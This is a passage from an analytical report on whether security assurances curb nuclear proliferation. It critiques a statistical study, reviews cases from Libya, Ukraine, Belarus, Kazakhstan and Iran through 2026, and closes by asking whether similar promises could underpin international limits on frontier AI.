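A more basic problem is that the agreements do not contain the promise Petrovics wants to measure. The paper describes an American negative assurance as a limited defence cooperation agreement "in which parties agree not to attack one another". It takes its data from the political scientist Brandon Kinne, whose paper *The Defense Cooperation Agreement Dataset (DCAD)* (2020) says that such agreements "contain no mutual defense or nonaggression commitments".

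Kinne's agreements set up routine military cooperation between two countries. A general agreement provides a framework for activities such as training, joint exercises, research and arms purchases, while a narrower "sector" agreement covers only one of them. Petrovics's limited agreements appear to be the sector ones. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, Pakistan and China signed several agreements on defence industries and officer exchanges. Agreeing to exchange officers did not commit China to do anything if India attacked Pakistan.

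The data omit the promises that states made in return for nuclear restraint. Kinne excludes agreements designed for problems particular to two countries, citing American treaties with Ukraine on denuclearisation as an example. The Budapest Memorandum would not qualify, and neither would the 1995 declarations, which were not bilateral agreements.

Defence cooperation could still be a rough sign of friendly relations. In earlier work, Kinne found that countries with these agreements have fewer militarised disputes. A clear association between defence cooperation and rollback would suggest that better relations help. It would not show that a promise helps, since a government can promise not to attack a country it otherwise treats as an enemy.

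The dates also pose a problem, because Kinne's data cover 1980 to 2010 while Petrovics's study begins in 1945. The main model includes a separate term for the years before 1970, so Petrovics seems to have treated those years as having no agreements. Anything that made rollback rarer in the early Cold War would then make agreements look more effective in the raw figures. According to Kinne, the first wave of agreements came in the early 1990s, just after the Soviet collapse, and included Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. All three had already turned away from nuclear weapons. Their new defence ties look less like a cause of that change than a result of it or of the end of the Cold War.

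### Which cutbacks the study counts

Petrovics's measure of rollback also fits the question badly. It counts any closing or shrinking of enrichment and reprocessing plants, whatever the reason. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up thousands of warheads but have no years of rollback in the data, because they closed no such plants. The clearest examples of states that received security assurances and disarmed are therefore coded as having made no change.

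The five nuclear-weapon states account for 58 of the 103 years of rollback in the paper's list: the United States has 19, France 13, Britain 11, Russia nine and China six. France and the United States are unlikely to have closed plants because another country had promised not to attack. Yet these cases make up a substantial part of the comparison. The raw figures for limited agreements include about 77 years of rollback, and at least 32 of those must belong to these five states, because all the other states on the list have only 45 between them.

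The study's clearer findings concern other policies. Civilian nuclear cooperation agreements are associated with rollback (coefficient 0.59, standard error 0.23, odds ratio 1.8). These agreements offer technology and often require inspections, so they are closer to the trade and fuel in other nuclear deals than to security assurances. Being the target of a militarised dispute is more strongly associated with rollback (odds ratio 2.8), which does not fit Petrovics's expectation that cooperation works better than coercion. But disputes are also associated with more expansion, and Petrovics reasonably calls the effects of force volatile.

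Petrovics then uses the model to estimate how Iran and North Korea would have responded in 2005 to a package of a limited agreement, civilian nuclear cooperation and more diplomatic contact. The package raises the estimated chances of rollback by more than 40% for Iran and 25% for North Korea. Only the nuclear cooperation has a clear effect of its own, so the estimates could be right even if the promise in the agreement added nothing. The United States did state in September 2005 that it would not attack North Korea, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb the following year.

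### Rewards and threats in Mehta's theory

In *Theory of Nuclear Reversal*, a chapter of *Delaying Doomsday*, Rupal Mehta (2020) sorts outsiders' options into positive and negative inducements. Mehta argues that a state is most likely to abandon a young nuclear programme when outsiders both offer rewards and threaten punishments, while military force remains possible. A change of leader in the target state can alter how well this works.

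In this scheme a promise not to attack is one reward among several, so a finding that rewards work would not show whether the promise or the money mattered. Petrovics makes the same objection to comparisons of "carrots" and "sticks" in general, including Mehta's 2014 dissertation. Some carrots may work while others fail, and combining them in one study can lead researchers to credit the wrong one.

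Petrovics's approach has the opposite weakness. It estimates a separate coefficient for each policy and adds them up, so it cannot show whether a promise works only alongside a threat. Both Mehta's theory and Pauly's assurance dilemma suggest that promises should matter most when paired with threats. A better study would keep the promises separate and also measure how they combine with threats, but it would need many more cases than have occurred.

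### Few programmes, disputed dates and promises with a purpose

By Philipp Bleek's count, which Gudbergsdottir reported for the Middlebury Institute, 31 countries are known to have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 16 launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Even in a statistical study covering thousands of country-years, those 16 launches are nearly all there is to explain.

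A hypothetical experiment shows how little we can learn from 16 events. Suppose the nuclear powers give promises to half of 160 states, chosen at random. Five states with a promise start a nuclear weapons programme, and 11 without one do. The promise appears to cut the risk by more than half, but even if promises had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur nearly one time in five. The real comparison is far weaker, because almost every state now has a promise.

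With so few events, one or two disputed codings can change a result. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan stressed this kind of disagreement in a 2009 critique of the statistical literature. India's programme, for example, began more than three years before Resolution 255 if it is dated from late 1964, when the cabinet reportedly ordered early weapons work, but after the resolution if it is dated from the preparations for the 1974 test. Italy might be coded as exploring the bomb or as mostly bargaining for status.

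Researchers disagree on how many countries belong in the data. Petrovics lists 38 states with some nuclear weapons activity, seven more than Bleek. The list includes Canada, with 68 years of activity, and Japan, with 67, which is almost the entire period since 1945. In the data, the closure of a civilian plant in either country counts as a retreat from nuclear weapons.

The selection effect can distort the results in either direction, and more careful coding would not remove it. The United States has tried to reassure the allies it thought most likely to build a bomb, and has offered assurances to opponents such as North Korea only after their programmes had become alarming. This can make assurances look less effective than they were. Other promises went to governments that had already decided to stop, which can make assurances look more effective, and nobody knows which error is larger.

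Petrovics tries to separate cause from effect by comparing each year's policies with nuclear activity in the following year. The delay rules out the simplest mistake, which is to credit an agreement with a cutback that led to it in the same year. It does not help if a government decides to give up its programme, signs an agreement because relations are improving, and dismantles its plants a year later. Fixed effects account for permanent differences between states, such as geography, but not for a change of government or the end of a war.

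A fairer test would require cases where nuclear powers gave or withheld promises for reasons unrelated to the recipients' nuclear plans. Southeast Asia comes close, since the dispute over how much ocean its nuclear-weapon-free zone covers has little to do with any state's plans for a bomb. As of 2022 the region's states still lacked the binding promise that Latin America has had for decades, and none of them has built a bomb, which is some evidence that they did not need the promise to abstain. But they did receive the 1995 declarations, and none of them was a likely proliferator anyway.

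## What broken promises did to later nuclear decisions

If governments take security assurances seriously, they should behave differently after a state breaks one. Several events since 2011 make it possible to check whether they do. Western aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, Russia attacked Ukraine twice, and the United States left its nuclear deal with Iran and later bombed the country.

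### Reputation against present power and interests

Political scientists disagree about what a government loses by breaking its word. Anne Sartori argued in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that states value a reputation for honesty because other governments discount the words of a state they have caught bluffing. Most states therefore tell the truth most of the time, even when a bluff might have won them something. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge an opponent's threats by its present power and what it has at stake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly let his deadlines over Berlin pass. Press found that American and British officials still took his threats seriously because Soviet power was growing.

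Both books are mainly about threats, but their arguments also apply to promises. If Sartori is right, Russia's attack on Ukraine should make other states trust Russia's promises less, though not necessarily promises from other countries. Press's argument implies that governments never relied much on the promise, and that the attack matters only for what it shows about Russian power and aims.

A state that builds a bomb after a promise to it is broken may have lost trust in the promise or learned that it faces more danger, so its reaction cannot settle the dispute. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a state with a 10% chance of severe attack half believes a promise. A bomb is worth 4.5 to it, less than the 5 it would give up to build one, so it does not build. If a breach cuts its belief from 50% to 20%, the bomb is worth 5.4 and the state builds it. If its belief stays the same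 but the attack shows that the danger is really 15%, the bomb is worth 6.75 and the state builds it too. Other states with a promise from the same government but no new danger provide better evidence, because only their trust should have changed.

States' decisions are also better evidence of how broken promises affected them than officials' statements are, because an official who already wants a bomb can cite any broken promise to argue for one, whether or not it affected his views.

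### Libya, 2011

In March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians during an uprising against Gaddafi. A NATO-led air campaign then helped the rebels defeat him, and rebel fighters killed him in October.

No written American promise forbade the intervention in Libya. American officials had said only that they had no interest in regime change, and the general promises of 1995 covered only nuclear weapons. But the intervention went against the understanding on which Gaddafi had given up his nuclear programme. Western governments could reply that this understanding never allowed him to turn his army on his own citizens. A ruler considering a similar bargain would probably care more that Gaddafi's had not kept him in power.

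*The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance* (Högklint, 2025) reports that Libyan officials were complaining by 2005, years before the uprising against Gaddafi, that they felt humiliated and cheated. The rewards for disarming were slow to arrive, and Western governments described Libya's disarmament as a result of the Iraq war. After the uprising, one of Gaddafi's sons said the lesson was that "you have to be strong" and never trust NATO. North Korean officials said Libya had been wrong to trust the West, and in January 2016 North Korea cited Gaddafi's fate to defend a nuclear test. Iran's leaders said events had proved them right to continue their own nuclear work.

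North Korea's decisions fit these statements poorly. It had tested two nuclear devices before the Libyan uprising, and it revealed a new uranium-enrichment plant in late 2010. In February 2012, four months after Gaddafi's death, it agreed to suspend nuclear tests and enrichment at Yongbyon in return for American food aid. The deal collapsed after a North Korean rocket launch in April, but North Korea would have been unlikely to agree to it at all if it had just learned from Libya never to bargain over its nuclear programme.

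In 2018, after John Bolton, the American national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korean disarmament, North Korea threatened to cancel a planned summit. Kim Jong Un still met President Trump in June and signed a statement in which Trump committed to "security guarantees" and Kim to complete denuclearisation. The talks failed the following year. North Korea had cited Libya when rejecting particular terms, but its refusal to disarm has enough other explanations that Libya's example adds little to them.

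Iran opened secret talks with the United States the year after Gaddafi's death and accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. However, as Högklint points out, that deal restricted Iran's programme without dismantling it, whereas Gaddafi gave up all of his. Iran had insisted on keeping some enrichment long before 2011, so Libya's example can at most have strengthened that position.

### Ukraine, 2014 and 2022

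In the Budapest Memorandum, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and to refrain from force. It clearly broke that promise when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022. In March 2014 President Vladimir Putin argued that a revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, to which Russia had no obligations, but the memorandum has no such exception. Bill Clinton later recalled that Putin had told him in 2011 that he did not consider himself bound by it. The United States and Britain did not break their own undertakings, which required little of them.

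On 19 February 2022, five days before the invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine would call for consultations under the memorandum for the fourth and last time. None took place. In December 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry called the memorandum "a monument to short-sightedness" and, Hoffman reports, said Ukraine would accept no substitute for full NATO membership.

Ukrainians became much more supportive of nuclear weapons. According to Kyiv International Institute of Sociology figures cited by Hoffman, about 30% wanted to keep them in mid-1994, and 73% supported restoring them in December 2024. The two questions differed, since the weapons were already in Ukraine in 1994 and the country would now have to build them. An Info Sapiens poll in November 2024 asked what would best guarantee Ukraine's security, and 31.3% chose nuclear weapons while 29.3% chose gradual accession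 to NATO. Hoffman calls this a direct repudiation of the 1994 bargain, but the two-point gap is smaller than the usual margin of error in a poll of a thousand people. Both 2024 polls also came nearly three years into a full-scale war, so they cannot separate the effect of the broken promise from that of the attack itself.

Ukraine's government did not follow public opinion. The country has stayed in the NPT and has no known weapons programme. After Crimea it sought an alliance instead, making NATO membership a constitutional goal in 2019 and applying to join in September 2022. In October 2024 Zelensky said he had told Trump that Ukraine would need either nuclear weapons or an alliance such as NATO, then explained that Ukraine was choosing NATO. The remark looks more like an attempt to get a better guarantee than a step towards a bomb.

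Ukraine's restraint is poor evidence that it still trusts promises, because trying to build a bomb would be so dangerous. Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, points out that for several years a state's enemies could sabotage or bomb its programme. He thinks this danger would begin to fade only once the state had perhaps a hundred weapons that could survive an attack. Ukraine would have to spend those years at war with Russia while relying on arms from governments that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons.

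### What Ukraine has asked for and been offered since

Ukraine's demands show more clearly what it learned. In the Istanbul talks of spring 2022, Ukraine and Russia discussed a group of guarantors that would include Russia. Russia wanted the guarantors to act only if all of them agreed, which would have let it veto help for Ukraine against a Russian attack. Ukraine objected, though its own draft treaty of 1993 had the same weakness.

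Ukraine has since signed 28 bilateral security agreements, mostly with Western governments, under a plan that the G7 countries announced in Vilnius in 2023. These agreements offer weapons, training and money, but none obliges the partner to fight. Ukraine and its partners have openly acknowledged this limit. The agreement with Lithuania, which Hoffman quotes, says that such commitments "cannot be an alternative to full NATO membership".

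The offers became more ambitious in 2025, as the United States tried to broker a peace.

- In August the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, said that the United States could offer protection resembling NATO's Article 5.
- In September 26 countries said that they would contribute to a force in or around Ukraine after a ceasefire.
- In November an American draft plan offered "reliable security guarantees". It would also have kept Ukraine out of NATO, limited its army to 600,000 and confirmed its non-nuclear status.
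- In January 2026 Britain and France signed a declaration of intent to send troops after a ceasefire.

Zelensky said in December 2025 that Ukraine could drop its bid for NATO membership in return for binding guarantees from the United States and its partners. A year earlier, the foreign ministry had ruled out any substitute for membership. Zelensky wanted the US Congress to vote on the American guarantee. He said the United States had offered a term of 15 years and he had asked for as many as 50.

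No settlement had followed by late November 2026, when the Kremlin said another round of talks with Ukraine and the United States would take place soon, according to *МИД Ирана* (2026), a report mainly about Iran by the Russian state outlet RT.

Ukraine still wants promises from other governments, but it now wants them to include troops, a vote in Congress and a long fixed term. In 1993 it had asked for a treaty, joint measures against an attacker and consultations. Sartori's and Press's theories can both explain the change. Troops give the country that sends them a present interest in defending Ukraine, which Press thinks is what matters. A vote in Congress makes sense mainly if a government is harmed by breaking its commitments, which is closer to Sartori's view.

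### Belarus and Kazakhstan

Belarus received the same promises as Ukraine and reacted very differently. In May 2023 its defence minister, Viktor Khrenin, signed an agreement on storing Russian tactical nuclear weapons in the country, and blamed the move on "non-fulfillment of the security guarantees" in the Budapest Memorandum. Russia said the first warheads arrived the next month. Belarus repeated the accusation in its military doctrine of April 2024, according to Hoffman. It was complaining about the Western signatories, above all their sanctions, which it regards as the economic coercion that the memorandum forbids.

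Whether American sanctions on Belarus broke the promise is debatable. In 2013 the American embassy in Minsk said that the memorandum was not legally binding and that the sanctions did not conflict with it. The memorandum forbids economic coercion meant to subordinate a country's sovereign rights to the interests of the country applying the pressure. Most of the sanctions responded to repression inside Belarus, which could reasonably argue that pressure to change its politics is coercion of this kind.

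The timing suggests that the complaint was a pretext. Belarus had objected to Western sanctions for a decade without asking for nuclear weapons. Its position changed after the disputed election of August 2020, when President Alexander Lukashenko came to depend on Russian support. In February 2022 about 30,000 Russian troops were in Belarus, and some of them invaded Ukraine from there. Three days after the invasion began, a referendum removed Belarus's commitment to being a nuclear-free zone from its constitution. Belarus then accepted weapons from the one signatory that had plainly broken the memorandum by force. Russia's record of keeping promises would have been a reason to refuse them. The choice fits Press's account better, since Russia had the power and the interest to keep Lukashenko in office. Belarus also does not own the weapons, so accepting them was not a decision to build a bomb.

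Kazakhstan comes closer to a fair test, because it holds the same Russian promise and Russia has not attacked it, although it also faces some new danger. In June 2022 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, sitting beside Putin at a conference in St Petersburg, refused to recognise the Russian-backed statelets in eastern Ukraine. Within a day Konstantin Zatulin, a senior member of the Russian parliament, said that territorial questions would not arise between friends, but that without friendship "everything is possible, as in the case of Ukraine".

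Kazakhstan has not officially accused Russia of breaking the memorandum. Hoffman takes this silence as a sign that the memorandum plays no part in Kazakhstan's planning, though it could also be caution. Kazakhstan shares a 7,644-kilometre border with Russia and sends about 80% of its oil exports through Russian territory. Its decisions suggest that it is not seeking a bomb. In 2019, five years after Russia seized Crimea, it ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In June 2025 it chose a Russian and a Chinese company to build nuclear power stations. It has protected itself by spreading its ties among several powers, much as it did before 2014.

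### Iran after the American exit from the 2015 deal

The deal that President Trump left in May 2018 had promised Iran sanctions relief, not safety from attack. The case therefore offers some evidence about trust in American commitments, but little about security assurances in particular.

Iran kept to the limits for about a year. In July 2019 it exceeded the cap on its uranium stock and then the one on enrichment, and it dropped further limits in January 2020. Högklint writes that Iran resumed work on nuclear weapons, but the news reports he cites describe these breaches of the enrichment limits. American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. But by June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

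The broken promise visibly affected Iran's capacity to build a bomb, but it is not known to have led Iran to decide to build one. Iran may also have enriched uranium to gain leverage for a new deal, which would mean that it still valued an American promise. It negotiated with the Biden administration from 2021 and, in 2025, with the administration of Trump, who had broken the earlier promise.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

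Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The general promises not to use nuclear weapons did not cover these conventional attacks. Iran may also no longer have qualified for the American promise, because the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found it in breach of its obligations the day before Israel attacked. The closest thing to a relevant American promise was in the Algiers Accords of 1981, which ended the hostage crisis at the American embassy in Tehran. The United States pledged in them not to intervene politically or militarily in Iran's internal affairs, but it is not clear that bombing nuclear plants breaks that pledge. Iran was angriest that Israel attacked two days before another planned round of talks.

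On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Killing the head of state is much harder to reconcile with the pledge of 1981. According to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026), Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him on 8 March, and the sides agreed to a ceasefire a month later.

In June 2026 Iran finally got a promise that covered conventional attack. Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) gives the wording as an American official read it to reporters. The United States and Iran each promised not to attack the other or threaten it with force, and Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons. They gave themselves 60 days to reach a final deal.

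The promise lasted little more than a week. An Iranian drone vessel reportedly hit a Singapore-flagged cargo ship in the Strait of Hormuz, and American aircraft struck missile and drone stores and coastal radars, according to The News International's *What triggered US strikes on Iran?* (2026). ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) reports that a second round of American strikes in July followed further attacks on shipping. Trump called the ceasefire "over". Iran's foreign ministry replied that the United States had violated every element of the memorandum, and Press TV's *Third betrayal of diplomacy* (2026) presents this as part of a pattern.

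Both governments have a reasonable argument. The memorandum committed Iran to use its best efforts to let commercial ships pass safely, so an attack on a cargo ship would have broken that commitment. But the ban on force covered operations "against each other", which would not include an attack on a Singaporean ship. The text provided for a body to monitor compliance, but gave neither side a right to retaliate in the meantime.

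The terms of the memorandum are better evidence than the dispute over who broke it. The United States had abandoned one deal with Iran and attacked it twice, yet Iran signed another agreement with the same president, but asked for much more in advance. The two sides would discuss sanctions and the nuclear programme only after the United States had begun to lift its naval blockade, license Iranian oil sales and release frozen funds. A binding Security Council resolution was to endorse the final deal. Meanwhile, Iran only had to keep its nuclear programme as it was. Like Ukraine, Iran responded to broken commitments by demanding more in return for the next agreement, though its demands may also reflect the needs of a country under blockade.

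### What Iran has decided about the NPT

As of late November 2026, Iran had not left the NPT or announced a decision to build a bomb. Most reports on its position come from state-controlled media, which are a reasonable guide to what officials said but not to what Iran is doing.

Iranian officials have kept open the option of leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports a September interview with Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. He said that Iran had made no decision and still followed the late Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons, but added, "we do not know what will happen in the future". On 1 November, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026), he suggested that Iran could leave the treaty if the fighting started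 again. In Sputnik Iran's *بقائی* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman complains that Iran suffered a military attack despite having belonged to the treaty since 1970.

Ebrahim Azizi, head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said on 23 November that members had registered several bills on withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could pass one urgently once the country's leaders agreed (RIA Novosti, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026). The same day, the foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said that Iran remained a party to the treaty and was committed to its obligations, according to RT.

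Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the attacks of 2025, and it has neither let inspectors return to the bombed sites nor accounted for its enriched uranium. The agency believes more than 200 kg of the most highly enriched material remains at one site. Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) reports Iran's argument that normal inspections cannot be carried out while the country is under attack. On 9 September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

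Iran's leaders may be holding back because they still see some value in membership, but they may equally fear another attack or be unable to enrich uranium with their main plants in ruins. Rezaei tied withdrawal to future American behaviour, which suggests that Iran is using the threat to leave as a deterrent, and the threat would be much less useful once Iran carried it out. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) adds that the American midterm elections seemed to have made a new full-scale attack less likely for the moment, which would also have reduced the pressure to decide. Without inspectors in the bombed plants, other governments might not notice a secret decision for some time.

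### Whether assurances are finished

In a policy essay, Hoffman argues that the United States and its allies should stop using promises like the Budapest Memorandum, because offering another "will persuade no state that has observed the past decade". He reasons that the memorandum failed in three ways: Russia attacked Ukraine, Belarus took in Russian weapons, and Kazakhstan gained no protection from keeping its side of the bargain. He wants future disarmament deals to include binding, enforceable commitments, and American policy to require either a guarantee equivalent to NATO's Article 5 or a timetable for joining an alliance.

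Hoffman's cases are good evidence that the memorandum did not protect its recipients. Whether it helped bring about disarmament is a separate question, and all three states did disarm. The failure could still deter later recipients from trusting similar promises, but the three cases involve a single document and the same dangerous neighbour, so they are weaker evidence about promises from a government with a better record or less to gain from an attack.

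His evidence that the damage has spread is weaker. He points to public support of over 70% for a South Korean bomb, a former Japanese prime minister's interest in sharing American nuclear weapons, and the Saudi crown prince's statement that his country would match an Iranian bomb. The crown prince first said this in 2018, four years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. South Korea and Japan are American allies. Dalton lists them with Germany, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine as friends of the United States that are debating nuclear options, and he sees doubts about whether American alliances will last as the main source of uncertainty. All of these countries except Ukraine have the kind of commitment Hoffman recommends.

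No state is known to have started a new nuclear weapons programme since 2014. This is useful but limited evidence against the claim that the breaches set off a rush for the bomb, because new programmes were already rare. If one state per decade started a programme, a rate invented for illustration, the chance of seeing none in twelve years would be about 30%. If the breaches had doubled that rate, the chance would be about 9%. On these assumptions, seeing no new programmes is roughly three times as likely if the breaches had no effect. Programmes can also stay secret for years, as South Africa's did.

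Giovannini draws the opposite conclusion from Hoffman's and wants to strengthen promises not to use nuclear weapons. She proposes that the Security Council make keeping these promises a condition of holding a veto, and that trade agreements in nuclear-weapon-free regions penalise nuclear threats. The veto proposal would need the consent of the states it is meant to restrain. She concedes that her proposals probably would not have stopped Putin. In 2022 she expected the invasion to deepen mistrust and obstruct nuclear diplomacy more than to lead to new bombs. The last two NPT review conferences failed, but non-nuclear states' mistrust was not the main cause. Russia blocked the first, and the second failed chiefly because of a dispute over Iran.

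The treaties Hoffman proposes as an alternative would also be hard to secure. He admits that the Senate might not ratify them, and American governments refused comparable commitments to India in the 1960s and to Ukraine in the 1990s. An alliance with Iran or North Korea is even less likely. If the United States followed his rule with those two countries, it would have to give up on disarmament deals or rely on other inducements, such as sanctions relief.

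The June 2026 memorandum contradicts his prediction in one respect, since Iran accepted the American government's bare promise not to attack after that government had bombed it twice. But in return Iran repeated an old pledge and left its nuclear programme unchanged. It made no irreversible concession before the American strikes resumed.

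## Whether promises about AI would carry more weight

Some researchers and governments now want international limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. If some states kept developing it while others held back, those holding back might ask for assurances like the ones non-nuclear states sought in the 1960s. A negative assurance would be a promise not to use AI against them, and a positive one would be a promise to help them if someone else did. No state is known to have given up frontier AI in return for either, so the nuclear cases apply to AI only by analogy.

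### What the current proposals promise

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has produced the most detailed draft treaty. It expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a scale that several existing models exceed. They would also keep any cluster of more than 16 advanced AI chips, about $500,000 worth, in monitored facilities.

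Scher and colleagues suggest attracting other states with "benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure". But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty describes fifteen articles, none of which is a security assurance. One reason may be that the United States and China would stop too, so the bargain would be less unequal than the NPT. Both would keep their existing AI, however, and could use it against other members.

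Two parts of MIRI's plan come close to a security assurance. Article XII would let members use force against a superintelligence project in an emergency or when other measures have failed, but they would have to stop once the project stopped. In Pauly's terms, this is a coercive assurance, not a security assurance. The plan's suggested first stage is a joint American and Chinese commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. That would be a negative assurance, but the description doesn't limit it to states that forgo AI, so it would give no state a reason to forgo AI.

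A member with a complaint against either leading power would also face the same kind of problem as under Resolution 255. The treaty's Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by unanimous consent, so each could block a finding against itself. Members would not gain an ally either. MIRI's *The Coalition* contrasts such a coalition with NATO because the coalition's purpose is to defeat a threat, not to deter one.

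*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) comes closest to discussing a negative assurance. It explores how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. But this assurance is meant for rivals that might otherwise attack the United States to stop it from getting too far ahead, and they would not have to forgo AI in return. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses similar "sovereignty guarantees", in which a leading state might promise not to develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons.

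An essay from Forethought advises "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan and South Korea not to build frontier AI themselves. It says they should instead demand continued access to American systems and insist that any American superintelligence be designed to refuse to crush them. This is nearly the full exchange of restraint for a promise of safety, but no leading state has accepted these demands.

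Proposals to share AI's benefits mostly offer goods and services. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) discusses sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money made from them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that such sharing could draw in states that are not at the frontier. Security guarantees appear in informal writing on the subject, but usually as one item on a long list of possible benefits.

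Britain's call for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, made on 30 November 2026, contains no assurance to states that forgo AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for the compact: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute to help make frontier models safe, without requiring them to forgo anything.

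### What a state would give up

A member of the NPT gives up nuclear weapons but keeps its right to civilian nuclear power. A similar line is harder to draw for AI, because the same general-purpose model can speed up medical research and help plan a cyberattack. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some beneficial capabilities, although it would permit existing systems and narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. Nobody knows how much income a state would lose under such an agreement. Forethought's essay describes a scenario, rather than an estimate, in which the United States produces 99% of the world's output after developing superintelligence.

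Most states would lose much less by forgoing frontier AI than that scenario implies, because they could not build it alone. Sweden came within a few years of a bomb with a domestic reactor programme, but frontier AI depends on a much narrower supply chain, which MIRI describes in a post about states outside its proposed treaty. American companies, mainly NVIDIA, design most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. According to Aarne and Petrie, no state has the whole chain within its borders.

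Most states give up little by showing restraint on AI, so a promise would change little about what they do. Their restraint would not show that the promise had worked, just as it does not for nuclear promises made to states that never wanted a bomb.

A few governments make the decisions that matter. China's is the most obvious example. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea must instead decide whom to supply with chips and equipment. A promise might influence that decision even if none of them ever planned to build frontier AI.

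### A lead that grows after the promise

Forgoing AI might leave a country steadily more exposed to the leading powers, whereas joining the NPT did not, because by 1968 the superpowers could already destroy any non-nuclear state. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could accept a promise covering the dangers it can foresee, then be far behind in technology and wealth when unforeseen ones appear. They think lagging states may prefer to use their existing military and economic leverage early to demand shared technology or a veto over the leader's AI development.

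Patell and Guest call part of this difficulty the power shift problem. In their simplest model, a state gains an overwhelming lead and then decides whether to exploit it. A state that wants to dominate others keeps its promise only if

m ≥ V

where m is the cost of breaking the promise and V is the gain from domination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that m is 12 and V is 10 when the state makes the promise. The promise then holds. If AI raises V to 100 and m stays the same, it fails. The cost may even fall, because a dominant state has less need of other countries' goodwill.

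Kydd's theory of reassurance has the same problem. In the earlier numerical example, cooperation was uninformative if the opening round was worth less than 0.67 times the final one. If the two rounds start out equal and AI then makes the final one ten times as valuable, the ratio drops to 0.1, and a hostile state would cooperate in the opening round and wait for the final one.

Making a large sacrifice in advance does not solve this, according to Patell and Guest. An aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid being attacked before it gets ahead, so it would make the same sacrifice to look harmless. They see more promise in sacrifices that a state can recover by behaving well. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and let the host seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.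 But a country made far richer by AI might not miss the chips, or might take them back by force. Patell and Guest consider such arrangements speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

Their argument is weaker if an overwhelming lead is unlikely, and they stress that one may not be technically possible. A rival that is unsure whether such a lead is possible, or unsure of American intentions, may need only a little reassurance to refrain from attacking, and may need the promise to last only until it catches up. With a seven-month lag, that could be soon, but the lag is an average of past years and is a poor guide to what happens if AI begins to speed up its own development.

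Leaders can also change their minds or lose office, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. The nuclear record offers direct evidence of this problem in American commitments, since one president signed the 2015 deal with Iran and the next abandoned it. But the record does not show how a government would behave if it had far more power than any government has had before.

### Breaches that are hard to see

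A state that broke a promise not to use AI in cyberattacks or propaganda might never be caught, whereas everyone would know if it broke a promise not to use nuclear weapons. Even the victim of a cyberattack may not know at first whether AI was involved, let alone which government was responsible. After an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham's office said in November 2026 that its speed and nature suggested AI tools had enabled it, but investigators were still working on the cause. If Sartori is right that states keep their word to protect a reputation for honesty, a promise they can break unnoticed should carry less weight.

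A promise about AI would also be difficult to word. Patell and Guest point out that AI could help invent weapons that contain no AI. A promise not to use AI against a state would not cover those weapons, much as the nuclear promises did not cover the conventional attacks on Iran. A promise broad enough to cover them would amount to a general promise not to attack. The United States gave one to North Korea in 2005 and one to Iran in June 2026, and neither had much success.

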